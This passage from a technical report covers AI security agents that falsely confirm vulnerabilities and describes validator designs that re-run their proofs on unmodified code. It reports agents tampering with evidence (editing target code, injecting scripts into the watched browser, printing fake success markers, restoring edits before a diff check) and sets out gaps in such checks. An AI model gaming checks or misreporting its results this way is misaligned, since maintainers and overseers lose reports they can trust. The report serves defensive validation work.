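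The XSS result is notable because the agent had to get past a real check. A preliminary study with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 suggests how an agent can do this. Lyu and colleagues saw the agent change the application's source code or write its script straight into the database, which a remote attacker could not do. They also saw it inject the script directly into the browser that the validator was watching. These are tampered confirmations. In other cases, the agent logged in as an administrator and used a feature that lets administrators add scripts. This is closer to the direct call to `copy_name`, because the agent forged nothing but had powers that a real attacker would lack.

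Without the browser check, the same agent often reported success after fetching a page and seeing its script somewhere in the returned text. But a website can display a script as harmless text, and many of these scripts never ran when the researchers replayed the cases in a real browser.

In May 2026, curl's Daniel Stenberg received a report from someone who had run Anthropic's model Mythos on 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations described in curl's documentation that the model had reported as flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as finding the word "confirmed" "a little amusing" when the AI had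 done the confirming.

The second, larger batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers (PoCs). Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. In the remaining report, OSS Scanner told the maintainers to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

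Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were bugs, but only five were vulnerabilities, as the e-mail had described them. The scanner's error rate was therefore 9% if the findings are judged as bugs and 89% if they are judged as vulnerabilities. The 9% figure is closer to what this report means by false confirmation, which concerns whether the evidence shows the reported fault, not how serious the fault is. Stenberg also notes that curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the 89% figure partly reflects a change in the project's own rules.

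Comparing the 9% with the 96% does not show that the problem has nearly gone away, because a company chose which 45 findings to send out, and nobody outside it knows how many candidates it discarded first. Stenberg also does not say how many of the 45 reproducers worked as described.

### What the recipients see

Maintainers and vendors see far more bug reports than any experiment covers. Their figures are useful for judging the burden of handling these reports, but they are much weaker evidence about agents than headlines suggest.

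The most extreme case is a batch of several dozen CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that appeared within days of each other in July 2026. All came from one GitHub account, and many were against SQLite. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), by a researcher at the software company JFrog, describes an audit of 55 advisories from that account. The audit found that 54 were invented and one contained a real bug.

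JFrog's researchers examined six of the SQLite advisories, three of which were rated "critical". They built the official releases with AddressSanitizer in clean containers and ran each PoC exactly as published. None caused a crash. Three were ordinary queries that ran normally, and the other three failed as malformed SQL or JSON before reaching the code in question. The advisories also contradicted the source code. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines in that version, and another described a function that the developers added only years later. A third credited version 3.51.3 with a fix in a file that had not changed since 3.51.2.

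The reports got that far because nobody had to run any code to confirm them. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, the non-profit that assigned these CVEs, relies on an honour system and often has no means of reproducing a report. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), adds in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project. MITRE apparently rejected the whole batch on 31 July, the day after JFrog's post.

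The figure of 54 out of 55 comes from one account, which security researchers examined because it was suspicious, so it can't be used as a rate for AI agents. The evidence that a model wrote the advisories is plausible but weak, since it is largely their style and the result of an AI-text detector. It is also unclear whether an agent ever tried to run the PoCs. Someone may have asked a chatbot for fifty advisories and submitted them unread, in which case no agent had reported a successful test.

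curl's figures cover a much longer period, and they need even more care. By October 2024 its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, had received 477 reports. According to the project's own *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), 73 of them (15.4%) were real vulnerabilities and 92 were ordinary bugs. Another 311, nearly two thirds, were neither, and one was still under review. In 2025 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5%, as Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, recounts. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, a decision that *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

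By April 2026 the rate had risen from under 5% back to 15% to 16%, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost every one involved AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also on Stenberg's blog. The earlier fall from 15% is therefore hard to read as a measure of how unreliable AI is. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring and that reporters often sent good reproducers. All of the several hundred reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

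So AI use rose while the confirmed rate recovered. One likely reason is better models. Another is that curl no longer paid for reports, which removed the incentive to submit many guesses in the hope that one would earn money. The project also left HackerOne and returned in March, around the time the reports improved. These changes happened so close together that curl's figures can't show how much each contributed.

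The confirmed rate also doesn't measure how often agents report bugs they have not shown. A report that isn't confirmed as a vulnerability may contain a forged log, but it may also describe an ordinary bug with a valid PoC. Before the OSS Scanner batch, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2026 were what Stenberg calls "just a bug". Curl also received plenty of wrong reports long before most reporters used AI.

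In the October 2026 slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a non-existent function in minutes but has to think hard about a real crash that may or may not matter.

Apple confirmed to the Financial Times that it had capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once because of a flood of AI-generated claims. A researcher who reaches the cap must wait 30 days before filing again or ask for a higher quota. Sims and The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* both draw on the Financial Times article.

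The cap suggests that Apple considers the problem serious, but neither article gives the share of reports that were false or the share that had forged evidence. The cap also initially blocked at least one good report. Bynario, a seven-person security company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks and tried to send Apple five of them, including one that could run commands with full control of a Mac. Unlike a cap, running the PoCs could distinguish a researcher with 50 working exploits from one with 50 invented ones.

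In all three cases, people handle the agent's findings before the recipient sees them, and their choices can matter more than the agent's reliability. The security company AISLE (2026) announced in October that 28 of 29 findings it had sent to curl in August were valid. This is a vendor's press release, but it includes a statement from Stenberg praising the accuracy of the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. In the batch at the other extreme, auditors found one real bug in 55 submissions. Both batches probably began with a language model, and much of the difference may come from what people did before submitting them.

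Recipients also rarely record whether a PoC was missing, broken or forged. A missing PoC is normal and doesn't suggest dishonesty. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample of published advisories for real projects that roughly half lacked a proof of exploit. Surveys also mix different kinds of bad reports. In a survey by the vendor Pentest-Tools, reported in ITPro's *‘I bought the tool to save time’*, a security tester counted 250 "junk" results among 300 AI findings, including duplicates, flaws that nobody could exploit and CVEs that did not exist. Of these, only the nonexistent CVEs involve any invention.

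Someone who runs a confirmation pipeline can get a more useful number by testing it on reports already known to be false, such as the one about `copy_name` or old reports that a project's developers have investigated and refuted. For each PoC that comes back, it helps to record whether the claimed run took place and whether the code was unmodified, because a pipeline that mostly receives invented logs needs a different fix from one that mostly receives genuine but broken tests.

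## Running the proof against unmodified code

Most false confirmations succeed only if the validator relies on something the agent controlled, such as its log, its copy of the source or its build. Independent re-execution makes this unnecessary, but how much it proves depends largely on what the agent was allowed to submit.

### What the agent may hand in

The strictest option is to accept only a single input file from the agent. The validator owns the harness, which feeds the file's bytes to the target. For the 64-byte buffer, the file could be `packet.bin`, whose contents become the packet. This fits the standard of evidence well because an attacker who sends packets to the program also controls only the bytes in them.

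An input file is enough to demonstrate a large class of bugs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz found in open-source projects, each with an input that triggers it. The median input is 259 bytes long. But an input file can demonstrate a bug only if the existing harness reaches it and the target then produces a visible signal. For example, Caliptra's runtime firmware used to accept certain mailbox commands without checking the caller's privilege level. Accepting such a command doesn't cause a crash, so a PoC has to send one from an unprivileged caller and then check the result.

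A script that drives the public interface can log in as one user and request another user's file, or send several messages in a particular order. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities, stores each PoC as an input plus the sequence of commands needed to trigger the bug. But a script can also print a success message or start a program of its own. If it runs in the same container as the target, it may be able to edit the target's files or database, as the XSS-hunting agent did in Lyu and colleagues' preliminary study. Running the script in a second container that can reach the target only through its public port prevents most of this.

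A test added to the project can show the most because it can call any function, substitute mocks for hardware and inspect internal state. But it also compiles together with the target, so it can replace almost any part of the target's code, as the harness with its own `read_packet` did.

When the target is an interpreter, an input file is also a program. A JavaScript file submitted against Firefox's engine can print whatever its author wants, so the validator should treat it as a script.

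It seems sensible to choose the format separately for each report and to pick the strictest one that can express the bug. The bug-finding system in *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) has to trigger each suspected bug from an entry point at the program's boundary, not by calling an internal function. If it can't build such a PoC, it doesn't report the bug. This rule excludes some real bugs, but it also prevents anyone from submitting the direct call to `copy_name`.

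### A clean run, step by step

The procedure below assumes an input file, though most of it carries over to scripts and tests.

1. **Fix the version.** The validator records the exact commit and the build environment. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which concerns coding agents in general, identifies each environment by its image digest, a hash of the container image's contents. It certifies that image and not a later rebuild, which might pick up different libraries. Shakevsky and colleagues have a separate agent compare the environment with the report before any proof attempt. It checks the version, component, platform, build configuration, dependencies and entry point, and it may send harmless requests but no exploit.

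2. **Build from source the agent never touched.** This means a fresh checkout, compiled with the released program's settings plus a sanitizer. Leftover files from an earlier build can carry a tampered function into an otherwise clean program. *VulValidate* (2026), a system for auditing vulnerability datasets, therefore deletes generated build products before it rebuilds. It works in a fresh container without the original workspace, and it also checks the identity of the source and the binary.

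3. **Copy in only the submitted file.** The agent's build scripts, settings and environment variables stay behind. The file gets a fixed name and read-only permissions.

4. **Cut the network.** Otherwise a PoC could download code or depend on a machine that the agent set up, and a working exploit could reach real systems. Some targets need a network to function at all. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study that re-ran published PoCs, sets a network policy for each case and directs attack traffic only at its own containers.

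5. **Limit time and memory.** A target that hangs would otherwise block the queue. The validator should record a run that hits a limit as its own kind of outcome, because a program that the operating system kills for using too much memory hasn't necessarily crashed on a bug.

6. **Run the harness.** It should run as a user without special privileges.

7. **Record the output outside the agent's reach.** A process outside the container should collect the exit code and the output.

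The last step is easy to get wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the acceptance check originally ran inside the environment it certified. The researchers dropped 32 flagged environments and rebuilt the verifier to run in a separate container from the agent, starting from a fresh copy of the image. It also keeps test outcomes in memory, since submitted code might be able to overwrite a report file.

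*SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of harder vulnerabilities, reads Linux crash reports from the kernel's serial log rather than the shell's error output, because any script can print a fake crash to the shell.

For the buffer example, Docker can handle everything after the build in one command:

```sh
docker run --rm --network none --memory 2g --user 65534 \
  --read-only -v "$PWD/packet.bin:/input:ro" "$IMAGE_DIGEST" \
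  timeout 30 /opt/target/harness /input > run1.log 2>&1
echo $? > run1.exit
```

The shell that writes `run1.log` and `run1.exit` runs outside the container, so the PoC can influence what the target prints but can't edit an earlier result. An exit code of 124 means `timeout` stopped the run, and 137 usually means the run ran out of memory.

Building the target is often the hardest part. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which bugs with detailed instructions failed to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler flags, library versions and operating system matched exactly. Their own building agent succeeded in 81.7% of cases. Its outputs include a patch that fixes compilation errors, and a target with that patch is, strictly speaking, no longer unmodified. The patch is acceptable if it predates the PoC attempt, the agent writing the PoC had no part in it, and the validator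 keeps it with the evidence.

### A server that accepts only an input

For *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a verification server that follows this procedure closely. They were studying how to protect software from attackers' bug-hunting agents by adding decoys to the source code. A decoy looks like a path to a real vulnerability, but it sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy, such as an equation without a solution. To measure whether decoys distracted the agents, they needed a count of real crashes that didn't depend on the agents' claims.

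Each agent received a read-only copy of a C or C++ project and had up to three hours to find memory errors. It could build and run the project itself, but it could write submissions to only one directory. To test an input, it called `submit_poc` with the file's path. The server copied the file into a fresh container with no network and limits on memory and time, then ran a sanitizer-equipped harness on it. The container images came from *CyberGym*. Each call took about 10 to 30 seconds.

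The agent got back two fields. `triggered` is true if the run produced a report from one of three sanitizers or ended in a segmentation fault or an abort. It is false if the run only timed out, leaked memory or was killed. `unique_crash` is the number of different crashes seen so far in the session, so ten inputs that hit the same bug in the same way count once. The server distinguishes crashes by the sanitizer, the type of error and the top three functions in the stack trace, ignoring functions from the sanitizer or the C library.

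Wang and colleagues also show their agents the exit code and the program's output. This probably makes debugging easier, although Zhang and colleagues' agents could get the same details from their own local builds. Neither choice affects whether a confirmation is valid, because in both designs the verdict comes from the validator's run.

After the session, a separate verifier replayed every PoC that the agent had saved and counted only the crashes that recurred. The agent also had to write a summary with a root cause for each crash, but this didn't affect the score. So an agent gained nothing by claiming in the summary that an input had worked, or by saving a file that had never crashed anything. Because of the replay, the result also doesn't depend on the answers the server gave during the session.

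The decoys happen to be a good test of such a server because each is a more elaborate version of `copy_name` behind its length check. The researchers placed five in each of 70 project versions. During one run on the XML library libxml2, the model Qwen3.8-Flash identified a path as a possible decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five PoCs for it, none of which the server confirmed.

Re-execution kept false bugs out of the results, but it didn't stop the agents from wasting effort on them. Across the five models in the experiment, the agents spent between 31% and 52% of the text they generated on investigating decoys. The validator did little work by comparison, taking half a minute or less per submission.

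### The 64-byte buffer on the server

Suppose the server's harness reads a file and passes its bytes and true size to `read_packet`. A file of up to 64 bytes fits into the buffer, and a longer one makes `read_packet` return -1. So `triggered` is false for every file, which is the correct result for a false report.

The agent cannot submit an invented sanitizer report as evidence. If it saves the report as its PoC, the harness treats the text as a packet, and `read_packet` rejects it because it is longer than 64 bytes. `read_packet` rejects `poc.c`, the source code of the stand-alone imitation, for the same reason. An agent can still delete line 8 of `packet.c`, write a harness with its own `read_packet` or add a build flag, but these changes exist only in its own copy. The server runs none of the agent's code, which rules out unconditional success messages, source-reading tests, vacuous assertions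 and direct calls to `copy_name`.

Errors can still come from the parts that the validator supplies. For example, a harness might take the first byte of the file as `len` and pass the remaining bytes as the packet. An agent could then submit an 11-byte file that starts with the value 64, and the server would return `triggered: true`. This harness has the same fault as the earlier one with the 10-byte array, but here the validator wrote it.

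Luo and colleagues ran their evaluation through designated harnesses of this kind and write that this avoids the false-positive problem because every PoC uses a trusted entry point. The claim is fair for imitations and direct calls but seems too strong in general, since it holds only if the harness uses the target correctly.

A crash may also come from a different bug. If some 20-byte packet crashed another part of the program, `triggered` would be true even though `copy_name` is safe. This didn't matter to Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to count crashes of any kind. A pipeline that confirms a particular bug report needs to check that the crash matches it. Lee and colleagues accept a PoC only if the sanitizer reports the right type of error at an expected location. If the validator finds sanitizer reports by searching the output for certain words, a target that prints parts of its input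 could also print a fake report hidden in the input file.

Because the server is strict, it also misses real bugs. It would return false ($\bot$) for an input that sends the program into an endless loop, for the slow path in Firefox's JavaScript engine and for Caliptra's missing privilege check. In those cases, $\bot$ would mean only that the format could not express the proof.

### When the proof has to be a project test

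MacDonald and colleagues' system, MJOLNIR, has an agent write each PoC as a test in the firmware project's own test suite. They could not use an input-only server because their PoCs have to deliver mailbox commands, firmware images and platform management messages, which a harness built for files or web requests can't supply. Many of the bugs, like the missing privilege check, also cause no crash for such a server to detect.

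The agent works in a scratch worktree, a separate checkout of the project's Git repository. It can edit files there and run build and test commands. When it has finished, it reports whether its PoC verified the finding. An automatic diff check then compares this claim with the worktree, and it marks the PoC unverified unless all of the following hold:

- The diff is non-empty, which means that the agent changed or added something.
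- At least one build or test command ran.
- The diff changes only test code.

The check can only lower the agent's claim, so it never turns an unverified PoC into a verified one. It also ignores the test's exit code, so passing the check doesn't show whether the PoC demonstrates the bug. A reviewing agent judges that afterwards.

A file counts as test code if its path contains a word such as `test`, `mock`, `fuzz` or `harness`, or if it is a build file. Anyone who copies this rule should match whole parts of a path rather than any run of letters. Otherwise, a production file called `attestation.c`, a likely name in security firmware, would count as test code because "attestation" contains "test".

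Rust needs an exception because Rust programmers often put small tests in the same file as the code they test. MJOLNIR accepts a change to a production file if the change deletes no lines and includes a marker for an inline test. The researchers acknowledge that this could let through a production change made alongside a test. In a Rust version of the buffer example, an agent could insert a call to `copy_name` above the length check and add an empty test below. MJOLNIR would accept the change because it deletes nothing and includes a test marker, but long packets would reach the copy before the length check.

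This design falls short of independent re-execution because the agent runs the test command itself, in a worktree it has been editing. The pipeline does record every command and its output, which makes an invented log easy to expose. It also resets the worktree before each finding, but keeps earlier build outputs to save time. This is reasonable for large firmware projects, since build tools normally recompile changed files, but it is weaker than *VulValidate*'s practice of deleting old build outputs.

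A bigger gap is that none of the three conditions requires the test to run on the code as it stands in the final diff. An agent could delete the length check, run the test, get an overflow and then restore the line. The diff would contain only a test file, and the pipeline's log would contain a real crash. An honest agent could produce the same mismatch by cleaning up after debugging. MJOLNIR also saves a script that applies the final diff and repeats the last command, so that developers can reproduce the result. If a validator ran this script in a fresh checkout every time, the restored check would stop the overflow.

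MacDonald and colleagues don't report how many PoCs the diff check stopped, but their other figures suggest that few of the findings still open at the end had failed it. Runs with Gemini 4 Argon on Caliptra's runtime firmware left an average of 22.7 findings open, 15 of them with a verified PoC. Of the other 7.7, 6.7 stayed open because the test set-up couldn't exercise the flaw. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 7 of 8 open findings had a verified PoC.

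These figures don't show that agents rarely try to edit production code. An agent can look at its own diff and undo an edit before making a claim. A finding could also fail the check and later get the label for a limited test set-up. The number of claims the check lowered would have been useful, because it would be a rare direct count of tampering attempts.

The maintainers' labels also provide little evidence about the diff check itself, because earlier review stages had already removed most of the doubtful findings. On two of the projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, maintainers confirmed all 15 findings that had a verified PoC, but also three of the four that had none.

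### The 64-byte buffer through the diff check

Suppose `packet.c` is in the `src` folder and the agent may add files to the `tests` folder. The table compares what the diff check alone would do, before any review, with the result on the input-only server.

| Form | Input-only server | Diff check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented output | Stopped | Stopped if no command ran; otherwise passes, but the recorded log contradicts it |
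| Stand-alone imitation | Stopped | Passes as a file in `tests` |
| Edited target | Stopped | Stopped, unless the agent restores the line before the check |
| Altered harness or mock | Stopped | Passes as a file in `tests` |
| Altered build | Stopped | Passes, because build files count as test code |
| Unconditional success message | Stopped | Passes |
| Source-reading test | Stopped | Passes if a test command runs it |
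| Vacuous assertion | Stopped | Passes |
| Unrelated error | Stopped if the harness fails to start; a crash from another bug passes | Passes, because the check ignores the exit code |
| Direct call with impossible arguments | Stopped | Passes |
| Mistake in the validator's own harness | Passes | Passes if the PoC uses that harness |

The diff check reliably stops little besides edits to `packet.c` that are still there at the end. MJOLNIR uses it as one part of a longer process, and it would be a mistake to copy the check alone and treat a pass as confirmation of a bug.

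The imitation passes because a new copy of `copy_name` in `tests/poc.c` technically counts as a change to test code. The harness that defines its own `read_packet` passes for the same reason. Mocks are harder to handle because many legitimate PoCs need them, and a rule based on file paths treats a fake network card the same as a fake length check. An ordinary test can print the unconditional message, so no suspicious file is needed.

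A validator can catch some of these false confirmations without using a model. It can accept only new files from the `tests` folder, discard the agent's changes to build files and compile the production code from a clean checkout. This defeats the added build flag and the restored length check. It can also record which functions of the target run, as Nitin and colleagues did by making every function print its name. A stand-alone imitation then fails because no function from `src/packet.c` appears in the record. The direct call and the unconditional message would still pass, since both run real code from the target.

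### Crashes that come and go

A run without a crash doesn't prove that the agent invented the crash it reported. Some real bugs depend on the order in which threads run, where the operating system places data in memory, or what an uninitialised variable contains. Luo and colleagues collected 29 public PoCs for recently disclosed vulnerabilities and found that 24 reproduced reliably. If about one in six public PoCs for accepted vulnerabilities is unreliable, a validator that treats a single failure as evidence of forgery will wrongly flag some honest agents.

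Repeating the run helps because an intermittent crash should eventually appear and an invented one should not. If a real bug crashes the target in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the crash once, the validator needs

$$
n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.
$$

| The bug crashes in | Runs needed |
|---|---|
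| half of all runs | 5 |
| one run in 5 | 14 |
| one run in 20 | 59 |
| one run in 100 | 299 |

At 10 to 30 seconds per run, 59 runs take about 10 to 30 minutes. That is reasonable for an important report, but probably too long for every candidate.

The validator can learn more from a series of failed reproductions by comparing it with the agent's claim. Suppose the agent's log shows a crash on every attempt, and the validator sees none in 20 runs. Even a bug that causes a crash only half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing none in 20 runs, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The two environments may differ, the agent may have changed something, or the logged crashes may never have happened.

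Running the same PoC in a saved copy of the agent's own container can narrow this down. If it crashes there but not in the clean copy, some difference between the two is the cause, and comparing their source files, build settings and libraries should reveal it. If it crashes in neither, the most likely explanation is that the agent invented the log. The length check in `read_packet` gives the same result every time, so chance can't explain a failure to reproduce the crash. An agent that claimed an occasional overflow there would have to explain where the randomness comes from.

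The validator also needs a rule for how many successful runs are enough. *SEC-bench Pro* runs each PoC several times on the vulnerable version and accepts it if at least one run produces the expected type of error. That is reasonable for a sanitizer report, because a correct program should never produce one. A stricter rule would throw away real bugs. For example, running each PoC only once would drop half of those that crash half the time. For bugs that depend on timing, it helps to save the conditions as well as the input, which is presumably why *VulValidate*'s evidence packages can include saved schedules.

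Accepting one success in many runs is much riskier when the signal is noisy. Consider a PoC that measures time and, through random delays alone, appears to succeed in 2% of runs on a program without the bug. In 20 runs, it has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$
1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.
$$

When a signal is noisy, the validator should fix the number of runs in advance and require the PoC to succeed in most of them. It should also count resubmissions, because an agent with unlimited attempts can resubmit the same PoC until it passes by chance.

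## Choosing a signal the agent cannot produce by itself

A clean run removes the agent's log, source edits and build from the evidence, but it doesn't help much when the PoC is itself a program. The PoC that prints `[VULN]` regardless of what `read_packet` returns will also print it in a fresh container, however many times the validator runs it.

Many bugs can't be shown with a single input file, so the validator often has to run code that the agent wrote. It then needs a signal that this code can't produce without the bug. Shakevsky and colleagues give the agent that inspects their test environments this rule: the target or the operating system must produce the deciding evidence, and the proof program "cannot produce that evidence by itself".

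### Six signals, from weak to strong

Suppose `read_packet` is part of a server, and the PoC is a script that runs in a second container and can reach the server only over the network. The table starts with the signals the script could most easily produce without the bug.

| Signal | How a PoC could produce it without the bug |
|---|---|
| A printed marker, such as `[VULN]` | Print it |
| A new file | Create it, if the script can write where the validator looks |
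| An exit code | Exit with that code |
| A named line of the target runs | Send a harmless packet that reaches the line |
| A sanitizer report from the target's own process | Trigger some other memory error in the target |
| A correct response to a secret that the validator chose | Guess the secret, or find it somewhere it shouldn't be |

A script can fake the marker, the file or the exit code with one statement, so none is much better evidence than the others. A file becomes better evidence if the validator looks for it inside the target's container, where the script can't write. In the Java tests of Gezgin and colleagues, the PoC and the target shared a file system. One PoC was meant to show that the library plexus-archiver unpacks files outside the chosen folder. The agent wrote its own unpacking loop, created a file called `exploited_marker.txt` directly, checked that the file existed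 and printed `[VULN]`. It had followed the instruction to check for a side effect before claiming success, but its own code had created the file, not plexus-archiver.

Even a file that the target creates can be worthless as evidence. The library plexus-utils runs commands for other programs, and the reported flaw was that it mishandled quotation marks, which let an attacker inject a command. One PoC had the library run `touch /tmp/command-injected` as an ordinary command, so the file would have appeared with or without the flaw.

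A sanitizer report ranks above the execution of a named line because it requires a real memory error, although a script outside the target can't easily fake either. A 10-byte packet runs the `memcpy` on line 3 of `packet.c`, the line named in the false report, without causing an error. Named lines are more useful for bugs that no sanitizer detects, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

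The sanitizer report has to come from the server's process, because a script can print a fake one or crash its own copy of `packet.c`. So the validator should read the output of the server's container and ignore sanitizer reports in the script's output.

### Requiring the dangerous line to run

PoC-Gym, the system built by Gezgin and colleagues, tests whether a named line helps. In its stricter mode it accepts a PoC $\pi$ for a vulnerability $I$ under this rule:

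$$
\text{RuntimeValid}(I,\pi) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,c = 0 \;\wedge\; \texttt{[VULN]} \in s \;\wedge\; \text{SinkHit}(\tau)\,\big]
$$

Here $c$ is the exit code, $s$ is the printed output, and $\tau$ is a record of which parts of the code ran. A *source* is where an attacker's data enters, and a *sink* is where that data can do damage, such as a call that runs a database query. $\text{SinkHit}(\tau)$ is true if the expected sink appears in the record. The rule gives 1 (accept) only if all three conditions hold.

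The expected sink comes from a static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it and proposes paths from sources to sinks. The system keeps the paths that best match a model's guesses about the files and functions involved, up to five, and makes a separate attempt for each. During a run, instrumentation records the code that executes. If the PoC misses the sink, the agent gets that feedback and tries again, up to ten rounds.

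The researchers tried 20 known Java vulnerabilities with three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b), with and without the paths. Without a path there is no expected sink, so the system checked only the exit code and the marker. The table splits the 116 accepted PoCs mentioned earlier by mode and shows how many reached the true vulnerable location, as identified by the official fixes.

| | Exit code and marker only | Sink required as well |
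|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 278 |
| Accepted | 52 (87%) | 64 (23%) |
| Accepted, and reached the true location | 22 (37%) | 43 (15%) |
| Share of accepted PoCs that missed it | 58% | 33% |

When the sink was required, the share of accepted PoCs that missed the vulnerable code fell from 58% to 33%. Gezgin and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to the sink requirement alone, because the agents in that mode also saw the suspected path in their prompt.

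The run counts differ because each vulnerability had several paths, so it is fairer to count the 60 combinations of model and vulnerability. With the weaker rule, 22 combinations produced an accepted PoC that reached the true location, and 30 produced only accepted PoCs that missed it. With the stricter rule, the numbers were 21 and 10. The stricter rule therefore removed two thirds of the misleading successes and lost almost none of the others, but it used more than four times as many runs.

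A third of the accepted PoCs still missed the actual bug, partly because the expected sink was a guess. In the hutool library, for example, a path-traversal bug was in the code that unpacks archives, but the chosen path led through code that lists the files in an archive, so the agent attacked the listing code.

The rule also doesn't require the PoC to enter through the source. In the paper's example for the web platform JeecgBoot, the record shows that the sink ran but the source did not. The PoC had apparently called a function partway along the path, like a harness that calls `copy_name` directly. Requiring the source to run as well would catch this, but would also reject a PoC that reaches the same flaw through another legitimate entry point.

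A PoC can also reach the vulnerable code without exploiting it. The paper includes part of the log from a SQL injection PoC that it calls successful. In that excerpt, the PoC builds a query itself, prints it after the words "Vulnerable SQL would be" and reports that the payload is in the query, but no database runs it. The check against the official fixes also tests only whether certain code ran, so 65, the number of PoCs that passed, is probably an upper limit on the number of genuine ones.

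Anyone who copies this design should also separate the instrumentation's records from the PoC's own messages. The printed log mixes the two, so a validator that searches the combined text might accept a record that the PoC printed.

### Two delays and a stopwatch

A PoC can't contain a prepared answer to a challenge that the validator hasn't issued yet. Dolan-Gavitt's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, gives a simple version of this approach from XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for finding vulnerabilities.

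Suppose an agent claims to have found an SQL injection. Some databases have a command, `SLEEP(n)`, that makes them wait for `n` seconds. The agent must give the validator two web requests, one that makes the database run `SLEEP(1)` and one that makes it run `SLEEP(5)`. The validator then sends both requests itself and measures how long the replies take. If the second takes about four seconds longer, the database has probably run the injected command. The agent can adapt the requests to the site, for example by base64-encoding the payload if the site expects it, but ordinary code does the timing.

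But the agent supplies both requests, so it could pick a fast page and a slow one. A stricter validator would take a single request with a blank for the number of seconds, then fill in the blank itself. Suppose it chooses 1 or 5 seconds at random in each of ten rounds. A page whose speed doesn't depend on the number would match all ten choices with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. The validator has to send the requests itself, because a script that received the number could wait that long before finishing.

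The same idea works for bugs that let an attacker read files. A weak validator requires a request that returns `/etc/passwd`, which practically every Linux machine has. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that made a quoting mistake, read the password file on its own machine and mistook it for the server's. A stricter validator requires a script that takes any filename and returns that file from the server, so the validator can choose a file the agent does not know about. But this test rejects some real bugs, such as a flaw that exposes only one particular file.

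Another option is to plant a *canary*, a random string in a place that an attacker shouldn't be able to read. XBOW put canaries in files and databases, and on web servers inside the target's network. An agent that returned the string had found some way in, whatever it said about the method.

### A challenge for each kind of attack

Antiproof, the system built by Shakevsky and colleagues, extends this to attacks that do more than read data. Its oracles test what the attacker can do, and they don't depend on which type of bug makes it possible. Each check has three steps:

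1. The oracle generates a random secret $s$ and prepares a challenge in the target's environment.
2. The agent's proof runs in a separate container and attacks the target over the network.
3. The oracle inspects the environment or the proof's output, and accepts the proof only if it finds the right response.

| Claimed capability | What the oracle prepares | When it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on the target | A script that writes $s$ to a new file when someone runs it | The file exists and contains $s$ |
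| Read files | A file that contains $s$ | The proof returns $s$ |
| Write files | Gives $s$ to the proof and makes sure that a certain file doesn't exist | The file exists and contains $s$ |
| Make the target send requests (server-side request forgery) | Gives $s$ to the proof and starts a listener | The listener receives $s$ from the target, not directly from the proof |
| Bypass a login | A proxy that returns $s$ when a request reaches a protected page without logging in | $s$ appears in the proof's output |
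| Take the service down | No secret | The target crashes, fails its health check or hangs |

A long enough secret is practically impossible to guess. Suppose $s$ is 128 random bits, written as 32 characters. A proof that printed a gigabyte of guesses would contain about $2^{30}$ strings of that length, so the probability that it included $s$ would be about $2^{-98}$.

For writing files and forging requests, the proof is given $s$ from the start, so the test checks where $s$ appears and who sent it. This works only if the proof has no access to the challenge folder except through the target. If someone mounts that folder in the proof's container, a one-line shell script can pass the test without going through the target.

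Shakevsky and colleagues ran the system on 50 open-source projects with 136 million lines of code. Static detectors flagged 17,574 candidates. Agents produced 1,212 proofs that crashed specially instrumented copies of the targets on the reported fault. The challenge oracles accepted 510 proofs. The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per accepted proof.

The gap between 1,212 and 510 varies widely by project. The operating system FreeBSD had 180 crash proofs and three accepted challenges, while vLLM, a program that serves language models, had 56 and 49. Some of the FreeBSD crashes may be useless to an attacker, and others may be exploitable in ways the agent couldn't work out. So a pipeline meant only to confirm bugs shouldn't require a challenge for every report. For the 64-byte buffer, a sanitizer report from the server's process is the right signal.

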